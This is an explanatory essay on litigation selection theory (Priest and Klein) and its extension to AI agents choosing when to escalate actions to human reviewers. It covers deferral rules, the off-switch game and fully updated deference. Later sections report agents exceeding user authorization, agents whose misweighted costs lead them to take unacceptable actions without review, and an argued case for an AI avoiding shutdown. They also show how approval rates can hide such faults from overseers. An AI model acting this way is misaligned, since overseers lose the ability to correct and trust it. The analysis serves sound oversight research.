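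The figure that excludes debt collection is probably the better guide. About 70% of suits over borrowed money ended in a default judgment, compared with 17% of other cases. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant fails to respond, and a theory about two sides bargaining over an uncertain verdict explains little about a dispute in which one side never appears.

The result weakly supports the limit hypothesis. The effect is small, and win rates differed widely even among groups with fairly high settlement rates. Among claims above $75,000, roughly the size of claim that American federal courts hear, Chang and Hubbard found no clear relationship. Under one-sided private information, win rates should move away from 50% as settlement becomes more common, but they found no sign of this. A 2017 study by Wei Cui and Zhiyuan Wang of lawsuits against Chinese government agencies also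 fits the limit hypothesis. Plaintiffs generally won less than half of these cases, but they won more often where a smaller share of cases went to judgment.

The Taiwanese records also include the amount claimed, which American court data rarely record reliably, so Chang and Hubbard could test the Landes-Posner-Gould condition. It implies that larger claims should settle less often because legal costs are smaller relative to the sum in dispute. Most Taiwanese lawyers charge a flat fee, so within each type of court procedure, legal costs stay about the same as the claim grows. Larger claims did settle less often. Outside debt collection, a claim twice as large was about one percentage point less likely to settle.

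Win rates also moved toward 50% as claims became larger. Settlement can't easily explain this, because large claims settled less often. Chang and Hubbard credit Klerman with a possible explanation, which is that plaintiffs choose which cases to file. A small claim is worth the cost of a lawsuit only if the plaintiff will probably win, while a large claim can be worth filing at long odds. The win rate in large cases is then lower because the mix of filed cases is different. (The explanation fails for appeals, where the same reasoning should apply but the win rate did not fall as claims grew.)

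The disputes that reach a court are already a selected group before anyone discusses a settlement. Eisenberg and Henry Farber built a theory of this earlier selection in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1996) and tested it on more than 200,000 federal civil cases. They assumed that individuals differ more than companies do in how costly they find it to sue, and predicted that trial rates and win rates would depend on whether each side was an individual or a company. Win rates can therefore differ between types of plaintiff even if courts treat them all alike.

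### Does the side with more at stake win more often?

Priest and Klein examined court records from Cook County, Illinois, and attributed many of the departures from a 50% plaintiff win rate to unequal stakes. Waldfogel's estimates also suggested that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, and defendants in tort cases.

Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller (1996) tested the idea more rigorously by measuring how several features of a case related to the plaintiffs' win rate. When the defendant had more at stake, the win rate was 3.8 percentage points lower. This difference was in the predicted direction but modest, and the probability of one this large arising by chance was between 5% and 10%. Most of the other features they examined helped explain departures from 50%. These included private information, disputes about the amount of damages rather than liability,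 and conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients.

The side with more at stake often also knows more. In malpractice cases, doctors have reputations to protect and know better than their patients what happened during treatment. Both facts predict that doctors will win more than half of trials, so a low win rate for patients cannot distinguish between them. Chang and Hubbard tried to isolate the effect of private information by comparing tort cases, where defendants usually know more about their own conduct, with contract, trademark and labor cases. Win rates in tort cases were 3.5 percentage points further from 50%, but the result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win.

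### What happens when researchers can see the settled cases

The best way to test for selection is to compare the disputes that settle with those that go to trial. Such studies are rare because little information about settlements is public.

David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2007) had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones, and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Klerman and Lee consider this perhaps the best test of trial selection. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. If half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of the claims that went to trial would. Anyone who judged malpractice claims from trials alone would therefore overestimate how often patients sue without good reason.

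This pattern fits a model in which doctors know whether they made a mistake, settle if they did, and contest the claim if they did not. It is weaker evidence that close cases go to trial, because whether a doctor made a mistake does not show how uncertain the verdict was.

Daniel Klerman (2012) found jury verdicts for settled cases in the records of thirteenth-century England. Private individuals could prosecute crimes there, and early in the century they could also settle with the accused. Later, judges stopped honoring these settlements and asked juries for a verdict anyway. For a time the parties probably did not expect this and thought that settling had resolved their cases. Klerman and Lee report that juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones.

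The figures also allow a rare check on the fifty-percent bias hypothesis, which predicts that the win rate in litigated cases will be closer to 50% than the rate across all disputes. Here it was further from 50%, because the litigated rate was 82% and any mixture of 82% and 37% is closer to 50% than 82% is. This does not refute the hypothesis, because the stakes were unequal. Defendants who lost usually paid a fine to the state, so they lost more than the prosecutor gained.

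Klerman and Lee also cite this study as an example of a low win rate for prosecutors, which is hard to reconcile with 82% of litigated defendants being guilty. The size of the gap between litigated and settled cases is therefore more reliable evidence than its direction. Even if the percentages were acquittal rates, the gap would still be 45 points, and the litigated cases would still be further from 50%.

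The main contrary result comes from New York City. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Klerman 2017) introduced a data set on cases in which the plaintiff's lawyer takes a share of the winnings. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) then used confidential closing statements from such cases, which record both settlements and trial awards. They estimated what each trial was worth in advance by multiplying the award by the overall chance that a plaintiff would win at trial. These estimates had almost the same average and spread as the settlements, so high-value disputes seemed no more or less likely to settle than low-value ones.

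This is evidence against selection by value, at least for those cases, but it is less informative about selection by closeness. The calculation gives every tried case the same chance of success, so it cannot directly show whether the verdicts in tried cases were harder to predict than those in settled cases would have been. Leandra Lederman (1999) did find selection by value in the US Tax Court, where cases with higher stakes were more likely to go to trial.

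Laboratory experiments avoid the missing data because the experimenter sees every dispute. Linda Stanley and Don Coursey (1990) had people bargain over simulated lawsuits while varying the cost of a trial and how precisely each side could estimate the result. More disputes settled when trials cost more and when estimates were more precise, as the Landes-Posner-Gould condition predicts.

George Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) found that people's estimates of what a case was worth favored their own side, and that the size of this bias strongly predicted whether they failed to settle. This contradicts Priest and Klein's assumption that errors are unbiased, but it supports the broader idea that trials come from disagreement. It also suggests that some disputes might not settle even with better information.

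### Testing the theory with machine forecasts

The theory concerns how predictable a case is before the verdict. Win rates can't measure this, because a 50% rate can come from close cases or from an even mix of clear wins and clear losses. Forecasts from AI models offer a way to distinguish the two.

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 civil lawsuits from 12 American states that began in state or federal courts between 1996 and 2022. Each time a party or the court added a document, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It used only what was on record at that point, including how similar earlier cases had ended. They trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

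The model predicted the right outcome 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement. It gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% for only about one document in twenty, but those forecasts were correct 95–97% of the time. The outcomes of a few cases can therefore be predicted almost with certainty from the public record, while many remain uncertain.

Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy. This is zero if the model is certain of one outcome and highest, at about 1.10, if it gives all three the same probability. Priest and Klein's theory suggests that settlement should be most common when the outcome is clear and become less common as uncertainty grows. Instead, settlement was most common in the middle:

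| Uncertainty of the forecast | Share from cases that settled |
|---|---|
| Lowest | About a quarter |
| Low to intermediate | More than half |
| Highest | About a third |

The decline in the settlement rate from the middle to the most uncertain cases fits the theory, but the low rate among clear cases does not. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are not really contested. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. The theory assumes that both sides are willing to contest the case, as the Taiwanese debt cases also illustrate.

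However, the pattern is weak evidence either way, because settlement is one of the three outcomes that the uncertainty measure covers. At maximum uncertainty, the model gives settlement a probability of one third. If its forecasts are accurate on average, about a third of those cases will settle, regardless of why cases settle. Most of the near-certain forecasts were of a win or a loss, which keeps the settlement rate low among those cases. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that the measure produces part of the pattern, and propose looking only at the uncertainty between a win and a loss.

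Their outcome categories also do not separate trials from decisions without a trial, a distinction the theory would need. They count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if the court record shows only a dismissal, so some apparently clear losses may be settlements.

A finding about the length of cases supports selection better. Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest because clearer cases ended earlier, leaving longer cases that were already harder to predict at the start. Among cases of the same final length, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84, so individual cases do not seem to have become harder to predict as they went on. Selection therefore seems to operate throughout a lawsuit as well as at the final choice between settlement and trial.

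Lera and colleagues found that tort cases were the easiest to predict, whereas Waldfogel had inferred that they were more uncertain than contract and property cases. These findings may differ partly because Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while Lera and colleagues measured how well a model could predict all filed cases. Tort cases could be predictable in general even if those that reach trial are unusually uncertain.

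*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes an AI model that learned from the US Supreme Court terms that began between 2010 and 2023, then predicted whether the justices would reverse the lower court's decision in 56 cases from the next term. The model was right in 82% of them, while always predicting reversal would have been right in 73%. Stiglitz also reports that the model was well calibrated, meaning that outcomes happened about as often as it predicted.

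If parties avoid taking hopeless cases to court, few forecasts should be close to 0% or 100%. Most of the model's forecasts were in between, with an average chance of reversal of 65%. The average may be above 50% because the justices choose which cases to hear and tend to pick decisions they want to overturn. The average was lowest in criminal procedure, at 54%. Stiglitz suggests that defendants facing prison pursue weaker claims because they have so much to lose.

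Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein. But a model with little information would also produce moderate forecasts. A model that gave every case the average chance of reversal would be well calibrated even if an expert could predict each result with certainty. Every forecast made with at least 75% confidence was also correct, which suggests some of those cases were clearer than the forecasts implied, though the number of cases is small.

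Another weakness is that the model made its forecasts after oral argument, when the justices' questions had revealed much about their views, and long after the parties had decided to take the case that far. A version of the model without the oral arguments was right in only 71% of cases, slightly worse than always predicting reversal. A stronger test would compare forecasts for cases that reached the Supreme Court with forecasts for those that stopped at a lower court. Stiglitz describes this test but did not run it.

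Accuracy scores can also overstate forecasters' skill at predicting this court's decisions, because the court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading language models on every case argued in the following term and found that conventional measures overstated how well the models did.

### What a win rate can still reveal

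Priest and Klein believed that settlement would keep the win rate at trial from reflecting the law or the quality of cases. Siegelman and John Donohue (1995) tested this using employment discrimination cases. During a recession, people who lose their jobs have more trouble finding new ones, so more of them should be willing to sue even with a weak case. If the parties recognized and settled the weaker cases, the win rate at trial would stay the same. It fell, so some of the change in case quality affected the verdicts.

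Klerman and Lee know of no other study that tests this hypothesis directly, but they note that many studies have linked outcomes to a judge's race, gender or appointing president. If settlement fully offset differences between judges, outcomes would not depend on the judge.

The evidence for the five hypotheses is therefore very uneven:

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Trial selection | Well supported. The New York cases are the main exception. |
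| Fifty-percent limit | Some indirect support where trials are rare, but most courts are probably too far from the limit for it to describe them. |
| Fifty-percent bias | Largely untested, because settled cases have no verdicts. |
| Asymmetric stakes | Weak support, which private information could often explain equally well. |
| No inferences | Probably false, though few studies have tested it. |

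Scholars still disagree about how well the evidence supports Priest and Klein's model. Chang and Hubbard regard the evidence as generally favorable, mainly because the model fits the relationship between settlement and win rates better than models in which only one side has private information. Klerman and Lee call the evidence for the two fifty-percent hypotheses weak and partly negative, because they ask whether the predictions themselves hold. Both views are compatible with using a win rate as evidence if the user also knows something about how the disputes came to trial.

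## What does the theory predict when an AI agent decides what to escalate?

An agent that is sure of the reviewer's verdict has little reason to ask for it, just as two parties who agree on how a court would rule have little reason to go to trial. Litigation theory therefore suggests that agents will mostly escalate cases whose verdicts they find hard to predict. This is an inference, because economists developed the theory for lawsuits and tested it only there. Some of its assumptions fail for AI agents, which changes its predictions.

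### Where the comparison with lawsuits fails

| Lawsuit | Escalation |
|---|---|
| A dispute | An action the agent is considering |
| The court's verdict | The reviewer's verdict |
| The legal standard | The line between actions the reviewer approves and rejects |
| The cost of a trial | The reviewer's time and the delay |
| A plaintiff and a defendant, each with an estimate | One agent with one estimate |
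| Settlement | Acting without asking, or dropping the action |

The last two rows are a poor match. Two litigants who both give the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning can settle for about half the damages. An agent has no opponent to settle with, and it usually can't take half an action. For example, it either deletes a file or leaves it alone, so the same uncertainty that lets litigants settle can be enough to make the agent ask.

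The lack of an opponent also removes the reason to expect a 50% approval rate. In Priest and Klein's model, a case slightly above the standard is as likely to go to trial as one slightly below it. An agent may treat taking a bad action as far worse than dropping a good one, and it will then ask more often about actions on one side of the standard than on the other. The closest parallel in litigation is a dispute in which one party has more at stake.

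### A model with one agent

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. An agent considers an action and estimates a probability p that the reviewer would approve it. For now, the reviewer is always right, and the agent wants what the overseer wants. It can do one of three things:

- **Act without asking.** If the reviewer would have rejected the action, this costs L, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L.
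- **Drop the action.** If the reviewer would have approved it, this loses a benefit of G, so the expected cost is pG.
- **Ask.** This costs c whatever the verdict, because acceptable actions go ahead and unacceptable ones do not.

Asking is cheaper than dropping the action when p is above c/G, and cheaper than acting alone when p is below 1 − c/L. The agent therefore asks when

c/G < p < 1 − c/L.

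The upper limit is the rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived. The agents in their experiments either escalated or acted on their own prediction, for example by granting or refusing a loan. Mistakes in either direction counted equally, which corresponds to G = L here.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete old files. Freeing the space has a value of 2, a review has a value of −1, and deleting something important has a value of −100. The agent asks for a review when it thinks the probability that the files are unimportant is between 50% and 99%. Below that range it leaves the files alone, and above that range it deletes them without asking.

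Calculating the approval rate requires assumptions about where p comes from. As in Priest and Klein's model, each action has a position on a line, and the reviewer approves those above a decision standard. The agent estimates the position with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. If its estimate is z standard deviations above the decision standard, then p = Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution below z. When σ is small, the agent asks only about actions in a short stretch of the line, where all positions are about equally common. All values of z in the asking range are then about equally likely, so the approval rate is the average of Φ(z) over that range.

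In the example, z runs from 0 (where p is 50%) to 2.326 (where p is 99%). The average is

[2.326 × 0.99 + φ(2.326) − φ(0)] ÷ 2.326 = 1.931 ÷ 2.326 = 83%,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Other costs give very different results:

| Cost of a review (c) | Value of a good action (G) | Cost of a bad action (L) | The agent asks when p is between | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 50% and 99% | 83% |
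| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% and 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1% and 50% | 17% |

Priest and Klein's 50% rate appears only when taking a bad action and missing a good one are equally harmful. When taking a bad action is much worse, the agent escalates even actions it is fairly sure are good, and the reviewer approves most of them. When missing a good action is worse, the agent also escalates actions it thinks are probably bad, and the reviewer rejects most of those.

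### Two different agents with the same approval rate

These approval rates depend on the costs but not on how many of the agent's candidate actions are acceptable. Suppose two agents face the costs in the first row, and both estimate an action's position with an error of 0.01. The standard is at 0. The better agent's candidate actions follow a normal curve centered at 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so 97.7% are acceptable. The worse agent's curve has the same standard deviation but is centered at 0, so half of its candidate actions are acceptable. Each agent correctly accounts for how common acceptable actions are among its candidates.

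| | Better agent | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable candidate actions | 97.7% | 50% |
| Escalation rate | 0.13% | 0.93% |
| Approval rate | 83% | 83% |
| Unacceptable actions taken without review | About 2 per million | About 14 per million |

An overseer who saw only the verdicts could not tell the agents apart, because both ask about the same narrow band of uncertain actions and the reviewer sees almost nothing outside it. The worse agent does little harm because it drops about half of its ideas. But its safety depends much more on predicting the reviewer well than the better agent's does.

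The worse agent escalates about seven times as often, because more of its actions are near the line. An overseer could use this difference only if they knew how accurately each agent predicts. If the worse agent's prediction error were about a seventh as large, both agents would have the same escalation rate as well as the same approval rate.

The approval rate becomes somewhat more informative when agents predict poorly. With an error of 0.5, the better agent would escalate 13% of its actions, and the reviewer would approve 90% of those. The worse agent would escalate 38%, and the reviewer would approve 81% of those. The approval rates would differ by 9 points, which is still much less than the difference of almost 48 points between the two agents' shares of acceptable actions.

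The approval rate does test whether the agent understands the reviewer. Suppose the worse agent, with its original error of 0.01, wrongly placed the standard at −0.1. It would ask about actions just above −0.1, and the reviewer would reject practically all of them. It would also take many actions between −0.1 and the real standard without asking, so about 3% of its candidate actions would be unacceptable and go ahead without review. If it placed the standard at 0.1, the reviewer would approve practically everything it asked about, and the agent would needlessly drop about 4% of its candidate actions. An approval rate far above or below what the agent's own forecasts imply therefore suggests that the agent has misjudged the standard.

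### What the agent may do without asking

Many systems don't give the agent all three options. A common alternative is a gate, where every action needs approval and the agent can only ask or drop the action. The agent proposes any action whose expected benefit is large enough to justify a review, which in the example means any action with p above 50%. Most of these proposals are clear successes that the agent would otherwise have carried out alone, so the approval rate is close to 100%.

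An agent may also be unable to drop anything, perhaps because its instructions require it to finish every task. It then asks whenever p is below 99%, and the reviewer sees all the hopeless cases too. The same two agents would have these approval rates:

| The agent can | Better agent | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Act, ask or drop the action | 83% | 83% |
| Only ask or drop the action | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |
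| Only act or ask | 5% | 2% |

The agents' ideas and the reviewer's standard are the same in every row. An agent could therefore have a 99.7% approval rate even if half its ideas are bad, or a 5% rate even if almost all of them are good. Comparing approval rates between systems with different permission rules would be meaningless without correcting for the effect of those rules.

A gate can still measure the agent's ideas if the agent does not filter them. If it proposed everything, the approval rates would be 97.7% and 50%, which are the true shares of acceptable actions. The near-perfect rate comes from the agent's decision to drop what it expects the reviewer to reject. (An agent could also change an action to win approval, which the model leaves out.)

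### When reviewers make mistakes or disagree

Real reviewers do not apply one fixed standard perfectly. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students labeled 156 scenarios in which an agent was about to do something for a user, such as edit a calendar or delete a file. They chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79 scenarios. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

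Disagreement of this kind gives an agent a reason to keep asking, however well it understands the case. Priest and Klein's court always decides the same facts the same way, so trials disappear as prediction improves. Lee and Klerman describe this consistency as a critical feature of the model. If the reviewer's line instead moves randomly from one case to the next, even an agent that knows every fact cannot be sure of the verdict. With a random movement of 0.01 and no error by the agent, the two agents would have the same escalation and approval rates as before. This assumes that the agent's decisions are judged only against what the reviewer would have said, with no separate right answer.

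Asking is less useful if a right answer exists and the reviewer sometimes misses it. Let p now be the chance that the action is acceptable, and e the chance that the reviewer gives the wrong verdict. The expected loss from asking is then c + e[pG + (1 − p)L], because the reviewer may block a good action or let a bad one through. If e is 5% and the other values are the same as in the file example, the agent asks only when p is between 87% and 98.8%. It asks about half as often as before, and the approval rate rises from 83% to 90%.

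Most of the change comes from actions that the agent now drops. If an action could bring a gain of only 2 but a loss of 100, the agent drops it rather than accept a 5% chance that the reviewer wrongly approves it. A careless reviewer can therefore have a higher approval rate partly because the agent brings fewer doubtful cases. If the reviewer were wrong more than about a quarter of the time, this agent would never ask for review.

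*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a related rule for a junior AI model that can hand its task to a more senior one. If the senior model succeeds with probability q, the junior should hand over a nearly finished task when its own chance of success is below q − c/L, where c is the penalty for a review and L is the penalty for an error. With c = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 99% for a perfect senior model and 89% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Reviewers can also become less accurate as the number of cases grows. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers who tired let more dangerous actions through when the agent escalated everything than when it escalated about two thirds.

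### When the agent's costs differ from the overseer's

An agent may weigh mistakes differently from the overseer, for example because its training rewarded finished tasks more than caution. Suppose that in the file example, the agent gives a bad deletion a weight of 4 when the correct weight is 100. It then stops asking once p reaches 75%. It escalates 29% as many actions as before and takes 44 times as many unacceptable actions without review. The approval rate falls from 83% to 63% because the agent no longer asks about the actions that were most likely to be approved.

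A different fault can also lower the approval rate. If the agent overvalues getting its ideas carried out and treats a good deletion as worth 100, it asks about everything between 1% and 99%, and the approval rate falls to 50%. This is a larger fall than in the reckless agent's case, but the agent wastes the reviewer's time without taking any more bad actions than before.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied how far an agent's and a person's interests can diverge before the agent's choice to act alone harms the person. In their model, the agent repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

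Overman and Bayati proved that under certain conditions, the agent's decision to stop asking cannot benefit the agent while harming the person. In the simplest case, both receive the same reward. If their total payoffs can differ by up to δ, the person is still guaranteed to gain whenever the agent gains more than 2δ by acting alone. There is no such guarantee for smaller gains, which occur in the close decisions where the choice to ask matters most.

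They also ran a simulation in which an agent had to cross a grid with lava on its usual path. Asking and overseeing each carried a small penalty, and entering lava carried a large one. The agent learned to ask near the lava and the simulated person learned to oversee there, after which the agent stopped entering it. Interventions occurred in about 28% of steps. Those were the right steps to oversee for safety, but someone who saw only those steps would get a misleading impression of how dangerous the whole route was.

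### How real agents compare with the model

Tests of AI agents have covered parts of this theory, mainly whether agents ask more when they are less sure or when more is at stake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them act on it or escalate. Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, as the theory predicts, but the fitted trend suggests that two of them would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy.

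Telling a model the costs did not always help. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, the share of its choices that minimized cost rose only from 62% to 64%. When the model could also reason at length, the share was 79%. Training it on worked examples of the calculation raised the share to nearly 100%, even in an area it had not trained on. But when the trained model was not told the probability, it made up accuracy figures and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

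The theory predicts that an agent will act less often as L, the size of a possible mistake, rises. Pochampally tested this on ten models, using pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by between 17 and 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced it by between 0 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 65 points. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else.

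The models gave those answers about actions that Pochampally showed them. When they carried out similar tasks themselves with tools, every model asked the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The tasks did not show the proposed action or mention permission, and either difference could have contributed to the drop. But a model's stated willingness to ask is a poor guide to the cutoffs it will use in practice.

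Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that agents consult users in an unrepresentative sample of cases. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they ran four models on 286 tasks and checked whether the agent did something the user had not authorized, such as posting from the user's account when asked only to read a forum. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 32% of 6,864 runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs with a consultation and 21.6% of the runs without one, or 19.2% overall. Anyone who judged the agents only by the runs with a consultation would have underestimated how often they exceeded their authority.

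Here the reviewed sample was better than the rest, at least by the end of the run, whereas in the 10,000-action example at the start it was worse. Asking may have helped, because the simulated user refused any unauthorized action that the agent proposed. Or agents may have asked when they had already noticed the limits of their authority, and the worst runs were those in which they hadn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software around it, its reasoning effort and the type of task, but they do not claim that asking caused it.

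People can also change what reaches them by writing the rules for escalation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote permission rules before a simulated day of agent requests. On the same seven actions, their estimated approval rate was 67%, compared with 40% and 46% under two other forms of oversight. But these participants answered only the requests that their rules sent to them, so the higher rate might reflect which requests reached which people. It doesn't establish that writing rules made anyone more lenient.

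### The off-switch game

The model so far assumes that the agent wants to avoid actions the reviewer would reject. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to accept human control. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action with an unknown value U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

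Suppose the robot believes that the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot waits and the person knows what they want, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, for an expected value of 8. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has an incentive to wait because it is uncertain about the person's preferences and believes the person's decision reveals something about them. If the off switch were equally likely to be pressed whatever the action was worth, as with a lightning strike, the robot would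 learn nothing by waiting.

The one-agent model above is this game with two possible values, G and −L, and a penalty for asking. Without the penalty, the agent asks about every action whose verdict is at all uncertain. The penalty creates the cutoffs, which leave most cases out of the reviewed sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot faces no such penalty, so it has a reason to consult whenever relevant uncertainty remains.

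Human error can remove that reason. In the example, if the person gives the wrong answer in more than a third of cases, the robot does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a more realistic person, who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, and derived a condition that weighs the robot's uncertainty against the person's unreliability. They illustrate it with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

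Making a robot as uncertain as possible would cause it to wait for permission too often and choose poorly among the actions it could propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, has little incentive to accept correction even when it is wrong.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their game. The robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A real AI system could also learn from conversations, records and past decisions, and once it has learned enough, it may no longer need to ask. The objection based on this possibility is called the problem of fully updated deference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), it came from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's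 organization, as a reply to the research program of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

The essay *updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of three goals is the right one and believes that humans know. If humans try to shut it down, this suggests that it has been pursuing the wrong goal, so it should let them. But it would do better to observe humans until it knows which goal is right, then pursue that goal itself, probably more effectively than they could. If it expects to learn this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

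This would be harmless if the AI were certain to learn the right goal. But its designers may have given it the wrong range of possible goals, or the wrong way of learning from people, in which case it would reach a bad conclusion however much evidence it had. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is uncertain about the color, so it has a reason to ask about that, but it has no doubt about the paperclips. A reviewer who answered its questions would learn nothing about the more serious mistake, which is the goal of making paperclips.

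The essay argues that simple ways of keeping the AI uncertain would not solve this problem. The AI has a reason to defer only if human behavior reveals something about which goal is right, but then it can learn the goal from that behavior and stop deferring. If the behavior is ambiguous because it serves several possible goals fairly well, a capable AI could probably find something that serves them all better. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not help either, because the AI would act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

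The objection is strongest for a very capable AI that can learn a lot about people without asking them and can resist shutdown. The theorem still holds for an agent that can learn only from the person's decision. The central disagreement is whether designers can specify a learning process that reliably leads to the right goals. If they can, little is lost when an AI eventually stops asking. If they can't, people can't rely on the AI's own uncertainty to make it accept correction, and they need another way to keep control.

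A milder version of the problem already appears in the one-agent model. As the agent's prediction error shrinks, its escalation rate falls roughly in proportion, whether its candidate actions are mostly good or mostly bad. An overseer would hope to see this decline in an agent that had learned the reviewer's standard, but an agent that had become confident in a wrong standard could produce it too. Only the verdicts on the few cases it still escalated, or a check on the cases it did not, could expose the error.

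## Which cases do deferral systems and appeals send to people?

An automated system can defer a case to a person when it predicts that the person will decide it better. Someone affected by an automated decision can also appeal to a human reviewer. Deferral misses errors that the system did not predict, while errors that nobody contests never reach review through appeals. With either route, the share of decisions that a reviewer corrects can differ greatly from the system's error rate.

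### From a confidence threshold to learning to defer

The simplest deferral rule compares the model's confidence with a fixed threshold, an idea that goes back to Chow (1970). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule for AI agents has the same form. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a handover, the model answers when it is at least 90% sure.

Designers often choose the share of cases the model should decide alone, called its coverage, and set the threshold to match. They need past cases with correct answers, and they hold some back to set the threshold. They need no data about the reviewer, because the rule applies the same penalty to every handover, however well the reviewer would do.

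That assumption can send people the wrong cases. A model that is 70% sure would hand over a case that the person would get right only 60% of the time. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer, which trains the classifier and the deferral rule together on a loss that includes the person's errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss as

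E[1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1}].

Here x is the case, y is the correct answer, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the person's. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the system hands the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is 1 when the model or person that decided the case was wrong. The best policy is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

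The two rules can send quite different cases to the reviewer:

| Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Who decides with a 90% threshold | Who decides under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | Model | Person |
| 97% | 90% | Model | Model |
| 70% | 90% | Person | Person |
| 70% | 60% | Person | Model |

The last row is a problem for oversight. If a case is hard for the model and even harder for the person, the model decides it. That makes sense for accuracy, but the reviewer never sees some of the cases the system most often gets wrong.

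This loss is hard to minimize directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more answer and train an ordinary neural network to choose among all the options. Their training loss for each case is −log q(y) − 1{m = y} log q(defer), where q is the probability the network gives an option, y is the correct answer, and m is the person's answer. This rewards the network for favoring the correct answer, and also for favoring a handover if the person got that case right. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimizes this loss arrives at the best policy. They argue that Madras and colleagues' loss lacks this guarantee and does not let the model adapt to the person.

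Joint training matters most when the model is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with a larger and a smaller group. A person is always right about the larger group, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and probably separates neither. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it sends the whole larger group to the person and fits only the smaller one. The combined system makes fewer errors, but the reviewed sample contains nobody from the smaller group, the only group the model decides by itself.

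Training a system with learning to defer requires the facts, the correct answer and a person's decision for each case. People must therefore have judged cases of every kind, including the kinds the system will later decide without them. Ordinary operation rarely produces such data, because people judge only the cases they receive.

### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) illustrates this with bail. Let X be what the records show about a defendant, D the judge's decision (1 for release, 0 for detention), and Y whether the defendant would reoffend if released (1 for yes, 0 for no). The court learns Y only when D = 1. A model trained on known outcomes therefore estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1),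 the reoffending rate among similar defendants whom judges released, but a judge needs P(Y = 1 | X), the rate at which all similar defendants would reoffend if released.

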